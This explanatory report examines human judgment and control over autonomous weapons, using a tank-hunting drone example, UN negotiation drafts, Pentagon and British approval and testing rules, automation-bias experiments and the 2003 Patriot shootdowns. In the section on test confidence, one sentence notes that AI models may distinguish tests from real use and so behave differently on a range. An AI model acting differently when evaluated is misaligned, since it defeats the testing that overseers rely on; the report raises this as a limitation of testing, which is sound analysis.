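A year earlier, Pakistan had clearly distinguished judgment from control in the group, as the same Korean article describes. Judgment means deciding whether an attack would satisfy distinction, proportionality and precaution. Control means being able to act on those decisions, by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. In the tank example, the commander may judge, after the formation scatters, that the attack is no longer worth the risk to a nearby village, but has no control over it because the radio link is gone.

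### Whether a weapon can fail a flexible standard

American officials left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. The Congressional Research Service quotes a US government paper that calls it a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, function and kind of fighting. On this view, people can exercise judgment when designing a weapon, planning a mission and deciding to launch. Israel gave the UN group a similar list: system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation.

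Air defence provides the strongest argument for a flexible standard. Singapore pointed out that incoming threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully in each engagement. Requiring approval for every shot would leave a ship undefended or lead the operator to approve everything. The crew can use their judgment better beforehand, when they decide when to switch the system on and which part of the sky it may fire into. A flexible standard can also require more judgment than a fixed one when there is time to think, for example when a drone watches a house for an hour before it strikes.

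The main objection to requiring "appropriate" human judgment is that no one can fail a standard that has no threshold. If a unit launches the drones on a 20-minute-old sighting, its commander can call that level of judgment appropriate, and could do the same if the sighting were two hours old. The Pentagon does not comment on individual reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requirement has ever kept a weapon out of service.

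The American side can reply that the law of war relies on equally open words, such as "excessive" and "feasible", yet lawyers can recognise a clear violation of either. The Pentagon also attaches requirements to "appropriate" that a weapon can plainly fail, including those for training and testing and the criteria that reviewers apply before approval. A drone that keeps seeking targets outside its assigned area fails regardless of how "appropriate" is interpreted.

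The critics reasonably reply that proportionality has a meaning independent of the attacker's opinion and that a court can apply it after the event, whereas only the Pentagon decides what is appropriate under its own directive. The requirement about area and time is also less strict than it looks, because the limits depend on "commander and operator intentions". If a commander intends a drone to search 2,500 square kilometres for a week, it can easily stay within those limits.

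But "meaningful" has no threshold either, so a treaty banning weapons without meaningful human control would still leave somebody to decide which weapons those were. The objection is therefore equally sound against the American phrase taken alone and the campaigners' phrase, but it is weaker against the directive as a whole. A treaty would, however, change who applies the test and what follows from failing it. Other governments could accuse a state of breaking the law, and the state could no longer settle the matter by changing its own policy.

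The two sides are also closer than their vocabulary suggests. The ICRC told the final session that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they can partly do in advance, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Canada likewise accepted that control can be direct or indirect, and that people can act before or during an attack.

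States still disagree about how much human judgment is required after launch. One proposed edit, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore called this impossible to put into practice. The tank drones would violate such a rule as soon as they lost their link, even if they then broke off the attack as programmed. Read literally, the rule would also rule out ordinary fire-and-forget missiles. A narrower rule, covering only weapons that choose their own targets, would allow those missiles but still prohibit the drones when their link is jammed, which is when autonomy is most useful to the attacker.

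### Limits an assessor can check

None of the four phrases supplies a number, but planners can turn each of them into settings that another person can read and verify. For the tank drones, an assessor would ask:

- which objects the software may attack, and whether the list includes anything that civilians also use;
- where the search area ends, and how the drones know they have reached the edge;
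- how long the drones may search before they must stop;
- how many attacks they may make without a new decision by a person;
- who can stop them, by what means, and whether that still works under jamming;
- what they do if they reach a limit before finding the tanks.

The type of target affects how quickly information goes out of date. A civilian bus borrowed for military use, the ICRC's example, may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon reaches it, while a tank is unlikely to change its role. Relying on a 20-minute-old sighting is therefore less dangerous when the target is a tank, although what is next to the tank may have changed.

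The twelve drones can make at most twelve attacks, because each one destroys itself. A robotic gun with a full magazine has no comparable limit unless someone programs one. An operator needs more than a button to stop a system. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, and feedback on its status, because an operator who cannot see what a drone is doing will not know when to intervene. Even with these, the operator may not intervene in time.

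The last item has the clearest American rule, which requires a weapon to break off or request an operator's input if it cannot finish within its limits. If the radio link is working, the drones could send back a picture and request permission to extend the search, but if it is not, they must break off. An engineer can test this on a range in an afternoon by jamming the radio, moving the targets outside the box and checking whether the drones break off.

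The UN drafts contained a longer list. In the CCW GGE (2025) draft of 18 December, states were to ensure human judgment and control through measures including a responsible chain of command and limits on the scale of the operation. The table traces the main measures through the later drafts to the final session.

| Measure | Earlier drafts | Final session, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | Included in December 2025 | The chair's text still had a measure on human judgment |
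| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Included in December 2025 | Still in the chair's text, as limits that users "can" set |
| Limit on the number of engagements a weapon undertakes autonomously | Included in December 2025 | Deleted |
| Use only against objects that are military by nature | Included in December 2025, gone by July 2026 | The ICRC asked for its return |
| No substantial change to targets or mission parameters without a person's action or approval | Included in June 2026 | Deleted |
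| Operation that people can adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain | Included in June 2026 | Deleted |

The deletions in the last column come from 한겨레21's comparison of the June draft with the adopted report. They matter for the tank drones because the fifth measure would have stopped the software from replacing "this formation" with "any tank" when the formation scattered. The adopted report may still contain a weaker provision on this, because hours before the adoption Turkey was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters. Turkey understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised.

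The group also removed a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Israel argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the sentence had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law. If the United States and Austria were both right about the law, the deletion changes no one's obligations, but it removes a sentence that an assessor could have used as a test.

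Several terms were also dropped because delegates disagreed about what they meant. Russia, India and Israel found "traceability" and "explainability" unclear. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, under which traceability would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that they can be reconstructed. Turkey objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability of a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that it was not asking for that.

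Delegates also disagreed about whether all the remaining measures are required or can be chosen among. The ICRC insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details vary, and noted that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. An assessor can use the list in either case, but a drone can fail for lacking a single measure only under the ICRC's reading.

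### Estimating wrong attacks in the tank example

Limits on area and time can reduce the number of wrong attacks, and a simple formula gives a first estimate of the effect. The expected number of wrong attacks equals the number of non-targets the drones encounter multiplied by the chance of misidentifying each one.

Suppose each square kilometre contains 2 civilian heavy vehicles, such as tractors and lorries, and the software has a 2% chance of mistaking any one of them for a tank. These figures are invented. The calculation also assumes that the drones examine every vehicle in the area.

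| Search area | Civilian heavy vehicles | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 square kilometres | 50 | 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 | 64% |
| 4 square kilometres | 8 | 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 | 15% |

A recognition system that correctly identifies civilian vehicles 98% of the time should still be expected to attack one of them over the full area. The last column assumes that each error is independent of the others. Software errors often are not, because a program that mistakes one combine harvester for a tank will probably make the same mistake with others of that model. When errors repeat like this, the average number of wrong attacks stays the same, but most missions have none and a few have several. A cap on the number of engagements helps most on those few missions.

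The formula's result depends on search time because new vehicles keep entering the area. If 10 more civilian heavy vehicles drive into the larger area every hour, each hour of searching adds 0.2 expected wrong attacks. A drone that circles all day is therefore riskier than one that searches for ten minutes, even with the same software and boundary.

The formula also applies to the second enemy company from the earlier discussion of intended targets. If five of its tanks enter the area and the drones recognise only the type of tank, the chance of misidentifying each one is close to 100% rather than 2%. This could add up to five unintended engagements under the American definition, although attacking those tanks would normally be lawful.

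A smaller box also reduces the number of successful attacks. If the original tanks are spread evenly over the 25 square kilometres, a box of 4 square kilometres contains only 16% of them. Wrong attacks and successful ones then both fall by 84%, and the ratio between them does not change. Proportionality depends on the balance between the two, so a commander who shrinks the box arbitrarily reduces the total harm without making the attack noticeably more proportionate.

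The ratio improves only if the commander has a reason to search in one place, for example because the area has only one bridge that can carry a tank. Suppose 80% of the tanks are heading for that bridge, the 4-square-kilometre box surrounds it, and traffic there is no heavier than elsewhere. The drones would then find five times as many tanks as in an arbitrary box of the same size, while the expected number of wrong attacks would stay at 0.16. Choosing that box is the kind of human judgment the American standard allows before launch, and an assessor can ask the commander to explain it.

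Whether 0.16 is low enough remains undecided. The Pentagon defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure, and the UN drafts contained none either. The commander has to decide for each strike, under the same proportionality rule that applies to an ordinary artillery barrage.

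## Getting a weapon approved and tested

Limiting drones to a search area around a bridge protects civilians only if the drones stay inside it and can tell a tank from a lorry. The Pentagon requires the armed services to test such behaviour before fielding a weapon. It also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice. In Britain, the level of approval depends on a risk rating.

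### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the senior review. A weapon needs no new review if an earlier approval already covers it. For the rest, the Department of Defense exempts four kinds of use:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel (equipment, not people);
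- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed crewless vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, for example by jamming a radar.

The tank drones qualify for the first exemption if they break off when the formation scatters. If they keep searching, they qualify for none.

The exemption for defending crewless vehicles, added in 2023, is the loosest of the four because it does not require a sudden or massed attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". A robot carrying supplies past an enemy tank formation could fire on the tanks in self-defence without senior approval, even though the tanks are crewed.

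The 2023 text also extended the exemption for bases to weapons elsewhere on a network. Under the directive's definitions, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even when it has failed, and the causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. A weapon that nobody can stop once the enemy jams it is therefore hard to fit into the exemption. Breaking Defense read the text differently, concluding that such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and its remote supervisor can no longer see what is happening.

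The service that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about whether the weapon is exempt. A working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing and other offices advises only if the service asks. Acquisition rules are supposed to make the service record its reasons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not name anyone outside the service who must confirm those reasons.

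### What the officials check

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Any of the three officials can stop a weapon at either stage.

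Formal development begins fairly late, after engineers complete a preliminary design. Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase, and Breaking Defense noted that the most advanced autonomous weapons were still in that phase. A service can therefore build a prototype and fly it on a range without senior approval, but sending the prototype into combat counts as fielding.

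| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design leaves room for appropriate levels of it | The service has demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within intended limits, break off or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
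| Failures | The design minimises them and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI principles | Plans for complying exist | The weapon's use will comply |
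| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Risk to non-targets appears as a separate item only at the first stage, when officials have a design but few test results. The tests before fielding should also reveal this risk. But target recognition often works less well in the field than expected from the design, so officials at the second stage have good reason to ask for the measured error rate.

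After a weapon is approved, the service must repeat both reviews if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, but the directive does not define "substantially".

### The waiver and the record of reviews

Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers the approvals and the criteria in the table. The duties to test a weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive, so they still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define an urgent need.

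Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of granting a waiver, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Pentagon must give its reasons, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

Very little is known about how the Pentagon has used the review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service also knew of none that year, according to Human Rights Watch. Every weapon may have been exempt or still experimental, or the deputy secretary may have granted waivers. By January 2023 the Pentagon would no longer say whether any weapon had needed the review, and it still would not when DefenseScoop asked that October.

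No public statement since then appears to confirm that any weapon has passed or failed the review. Lawmakers may know more from the annual report that the Pentagon must send them. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced in June, would add requirements for reviewing and verifying these weapons, but it is not law.

Observers also disagree about what the review is for. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" and makes it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 text in effect gave project managers permission to proceed, because they could now see which criteria they had to meet. Both are probably right that a clear procedure encourages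 applications. The review can also stop a bad weapon, but its results aren't published, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it has.

### What the tests must show

The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone exempt from senior review still has to meet them. The Pentagon requires verification, which checks that engineers built the weapon to its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. It also requires realistic trials during development and under operational conditions.

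Realistic trials need an opponent who adapts. The Pentagon wants confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the tank drones, a team playing the enemy might put up decoys, jam satellite navigation, drape nets over the tanks or park them among tractors. If a decoy fools the drone, the weapon has failed under the directive, even if its software ran correctly.

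Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions that nobody designed but that arise from how parts of a system interact. For example, twelve drones that share information might all accept one drone's mistake and attack the same lorry. Testing a single drone would not reveal this.

After the first round of operational testing, every software change needs further tests to check that it has not weakened a critical safety feature. Engineers describe a weapon by its operating states, such as flying to the area, searching, attacking and breaking off, and by a matrix of the permitted moves between them. Suppose the tank drones can go from "link lost" only to "breaking off", and an update also lets them go to "searching". The update might be only a few lines of code, but because it alters the matrix, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may order new trials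 of the whole weapon. The update would also give the drones an autonomous mode, so they would need senior approval.

The Pentagon also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. If the enemy repaints its tanks and the software mistakes them for buses, the unit needs a correction within days. This requirement conflicts with the retesting rule because each correction produces software that nobody has tested in the field.

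### What sufficient confidence costs

All this testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. The directive doesn't quantify this confidence. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but doesn't include any thresholds. It does base the standard on the consequences of a mistake, so a weapon that could kill civilians needs stronger evidence than one that could only waste a missile.

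A short calculation gives an idea of how much evidence that might be. Let *p* be the probability that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle when it encounters one. If the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence once a weapon that bad would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

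Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small. So after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The last column of the table applies each rate to the earlier estimate of 50 civilian heavy vehicles in the 25-square-kilometre search area.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expected wrong attacks at that rate |
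|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 299 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 0.005 |

A test range that could stage 20 realistic encounters a day would need 150 days, or 3,000 trials, to show that a drone's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided the drone never failed. If it failed once, the testers would need about 4,700 trials in all. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

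The evidence is usually weaker than the number of trials suggests. Twelve drones with identical software that fly over the same tractor do not provide twelve independent trials. Trials in a summer desert reveal little about how the software will perform in a winter forest. The enemy looks for conditions in which the software fails, so the failure rate in combat may be higher than in a random sample of trials. The calculation also assumes that software behaves the same way on a range as in combat, which may not hold for AI models that can distinguish tests from real use.

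A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, and the Pentagon wants testers to use automated tools "whenever feasible" to check software changes. But 3,000 simulated trials without a failure only put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator. Testers still need enough real flights to show that the drone responds to a real tractor as it does to a simulated one.

Changing the software can restart the count, because the 3,000 trials are evidence about one trained model and retraining produces another. Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules*, an article about speeding up weapons reviews, that even small changes to a dataset can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and that testing can take longer than a developer needs to produce the next version. If engineers retrained the drones every two weeks and the count restarted each time, the range could complete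 only 280 trials per version. That is enough to show a failure rate below about 1.1%, and testing for more months would not lower that figure while the retraining continued.

For a new or revised operating state, the Pentagon asks for "appropriate and tailored" additional tests, which lets testers count some of the old evidence without starting again. This is reasonable if the update changes only the drone's flight path, but much less so if it changes how the drone recognises a tank. Designers can help by writing the search boundary and the timer in conventional code, separate from the neural network, so that the evidence for those limits remains valid when the network changes.

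### Legal review and retrained models

A legal review determines whether a unit could lawfully use the weapon at all. It is separate from the senior review, and an exemption from one does not cover the other. According to Wood and Hamilton, the United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and another Pentagon directive, 5000.01, now requires them. The services must check that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify complies with domestic and international law.

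A legal reviewer does not approve particular attacks, but mainly assesses whether a unit can direct the tank drones at military objectives and limit their effects. This assessment depends on test results, because the reviewer cannot tell from the design how often a neural network mistakes a tractor for a tank. The reviewer might find the drones lawful in open country but advise against using them near towns.

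Whether a retrained model needs a new legal review is less clear. Directive 3000.09 requires one for a "modification" but does not define the word. There is a good case for counting retraining as a modification, because the network chooses what the drone attacks and the lawyers only reviewed evidence about the network before it was retrained. But a full review of every fortnightly update would make updates almost useless, and an update that reduces mistakes makes the weapon easier to use lawfully.

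The most workable test is whether the new version changes a fact the lawyers relied on. If engineers add pictures of the same tanks in snow, and measurements show that the error rate for civilian vehicles has not risen, the earlier conclusion should still hold. If they add lorries to the list of targets, the drones need a new review, because civilians drive lorries too. This change would probably also need new senior approval, because under the directive the earlier approval does not cover a substantially different set of targets.

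Wood and Hamilton propose that lawyers and operational advisers work inside defence companies and comment throughout development, so that review starts before the weapon is almost finished. This could catch a legal defect before engineers have built several versions on top of it. It would not reduce the number of trials, and Wood and Hamilton concede that their proposal is "no silver bullet". The advisers would give input only when the company wanted it, so a company could choose not to ask about an awkward problem.

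### The British approval steps

The Ministry of Defence has no equivalent of the American exemptions. Under JSP 936, every use of AI within the rulebook's scope gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers in exceptional cases |
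| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry running the project, such as one of the services |

The Ministry of Defence singles out AI "in kinetic effects", which includes weapons, for special attention, but an autonomous weapon does not automatically go to the most senior level for approval. Teams base the level of approval on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Assuming that the search boundary works would lower the tank drones' risk rating, so a more junior body might approve them before tests have shown that it does.

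Outsiders cannot reproduce the rating because the ministry's method for assessing ethical risk is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is unavailable to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for developers, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

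British testing rules are more specific about machine learning than the American ones. Teams must define the conditions the AI is designed for, test it throughout those conditions and at their edges, and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside them. They must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification. After retraining, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones, because a network that learns to recognise a new tank can lose the ability to recognise an old one. Users must monitor the AI's performance in service.

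The ministry also gives teams a benchmark that the Pentagon's directive lacks. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. If soldiers misidentify 1 vehicle in 100, the drones would need about 300 trials without an error, rather than 3,000, to show that they do no worse. The comparison is fair only if somebody has measured the soldiers' error rate in similar conditions. It also overlooks that, unlike soldiers, drones with the same software can all repeat the same mistake.

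The British rules require teams to obtain legal advice at the start of a project and "at any relevant stages" afterwards. They do not specify whether retraining is such a stage. For assurance, each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement backed by evidence. All have appointed one, according to the UK Defence Journal's description of a ministry report. The ministry admits in its cover note that JSP 936 is in many ways an "ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

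### Whether the Pentagon can carry out the checks

Both American reviews include a check that the weapon's AI follows the Pentagon's ethical principles and its 2022 "Responsible AI" plan for making AI safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, audited how far the Pentagon had carried out that plan. The audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), covers military AI in general, from image analysis to target recognition, and does not assess the senior review of weapons.

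The plan contains 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and processes for applying the principles. The chief digital and AI officer oversees them, and the services and agencies carry out most of them. According to GAO, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. GAO found that the chief digital and AI officer's organisation had problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the officer address the staff shortage and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where the services discuss Responsible AI.

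The office for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The forum did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and during that time officials from four parts of the department had problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Pentagon accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

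By April 2026 the Pentagon had finished 35 of the 64 lines of effort, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). That is about 55%, against its own target of 76% by the end of fiscal year 2025. It also had no measure of whether the finished work was making AI more trustworthy. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, but the answers suggest that an official who signs off on compliance may have little evidence to rely on.

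In August 2025, the Pentagon also changed who the chief AI officer reports to, from the deputy secretary of defense to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary is one of the three officials who approve weapons before development, so the chief AI officer's representative on the working group now advises on reviews in which the officer's superior has a vote. That may improve coordination, but it makes the advice less independent.

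Independent testing is also limited. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) covers a GAO report from June on a fast-track route for buying weapons of all kinds. In February, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous tests on every route, whether or not the independent office is involved, so for most fast-track weapons the service that wants the weapon also decides how much testing is enough. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes another GAO audit, which found that the department's testing policies did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during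 development.

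## Checking whether supervisors exercise the judgment required

Field trials test the drones, but the rules also rely on the people supervising them. Suppose the radio link in the tank example still works. A drone finds a vehicle, labels it a tank, and sends its operator a picture with a request to attack. The operator has ten seconds to decide, glances at the picture and approves. The drone is formally semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Whether that person exercised any judgment depends on how people treat advice from a machine that is usually right.

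### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes two forms of it. An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a tractor that the software has labelled a tank. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, for example when the software does not flag a bus parked beside a tank. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment.

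The political declaration that the United States issued in 2023 urges states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that a May 2025 draft from the UN talks asked for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias. Neither passage offers a way to measure it.

### Experiments with aircraft identification

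Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the American directive, helped run two of the most relevant experiments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

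Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to follow an AI's advice.

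However, participants may have been right to change their answers. On average, they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, so these results are better evidence of reliance on AI than of excessive reliance.

The West Point study addresses the question more directly. In May 2025 its researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had some university education. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

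| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

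The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice.

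The last row probably isn't evidence that both groups distrust good advice. The study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Its 516 cadet rounds are close to the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the count appears to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

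The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs. The adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a label. The researchers regard this as well-judged trust, and it would be reasonable outside the laboratory if the tests were good. But a unit that received a badly tested drone with a reassuring certificate could trust it too much.

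Evidence about serving officers is still missing. Kahn and colleagues say their work provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they leave sergeants and mid-career officers to future research.

A survey task can show whether training or the description of a system changes how people respond to advice, but not how often a tired operator would approve a wrong strike. Nobody dies if a participant misidentifies an aircraft, and no commander is waiting for the answer. High stakes could make people more careful, but fear of letting an enemy escape could make them less careful. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission.

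The experimental results are probably too optimistic because the AI was wrong about half the time, which no army would accept in a real system. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As software improves and makes fewer mistakes, its users may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

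### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The best official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry into the first shootdown.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's two crew members.

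The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry also criticised Patriot training for teaching crews to act fast, fire early and trust the system. The software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, had the crew held their fire.

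The software was already using the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying something as a missile. When the query went unanswered, the crew therefore only confirmed a fact that had helped to produce the error, rather than independently checking the symbol.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes, meaning that the unit was working without its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. According to Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, yet in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. The British description of a crew deciding whether to fire fits the semi-automatic mode.

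In the other fatal shootdown, on 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, FlightGlobal reported. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's advisory panel, attributed the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents to a series of human and machine failures. The Georgetown study reports that the board found fault with the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

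Explanations based on "automation bias" may put too much weight on the operators' psychology. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado followed their training and rules, using the information they had. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the cause in how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot accident, the system tracked missiles less accurately the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. On this view, better supervisors would have helped less than better contact between soldiers and programmers. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

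Both explanations for the loss of the Tornado in 2003 have support. The broad criteria were a software fault that the crew could not see, and their training discouraged the delay that might have saved the aircraft.

### Patriot compared with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. Both systems can identify aircraft, rank threats and fire automatically while a person watches and can call off the attack. The Georgetown study compares how the two services use them.

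| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic mode, for speed | Several sailors help to identify each aircraft, even with automatic functions on |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that identification equipment may fail |
| Best-known failure | Crews accepted wrong identifications in 2003 | A crew disregarded correct information in 1988 |

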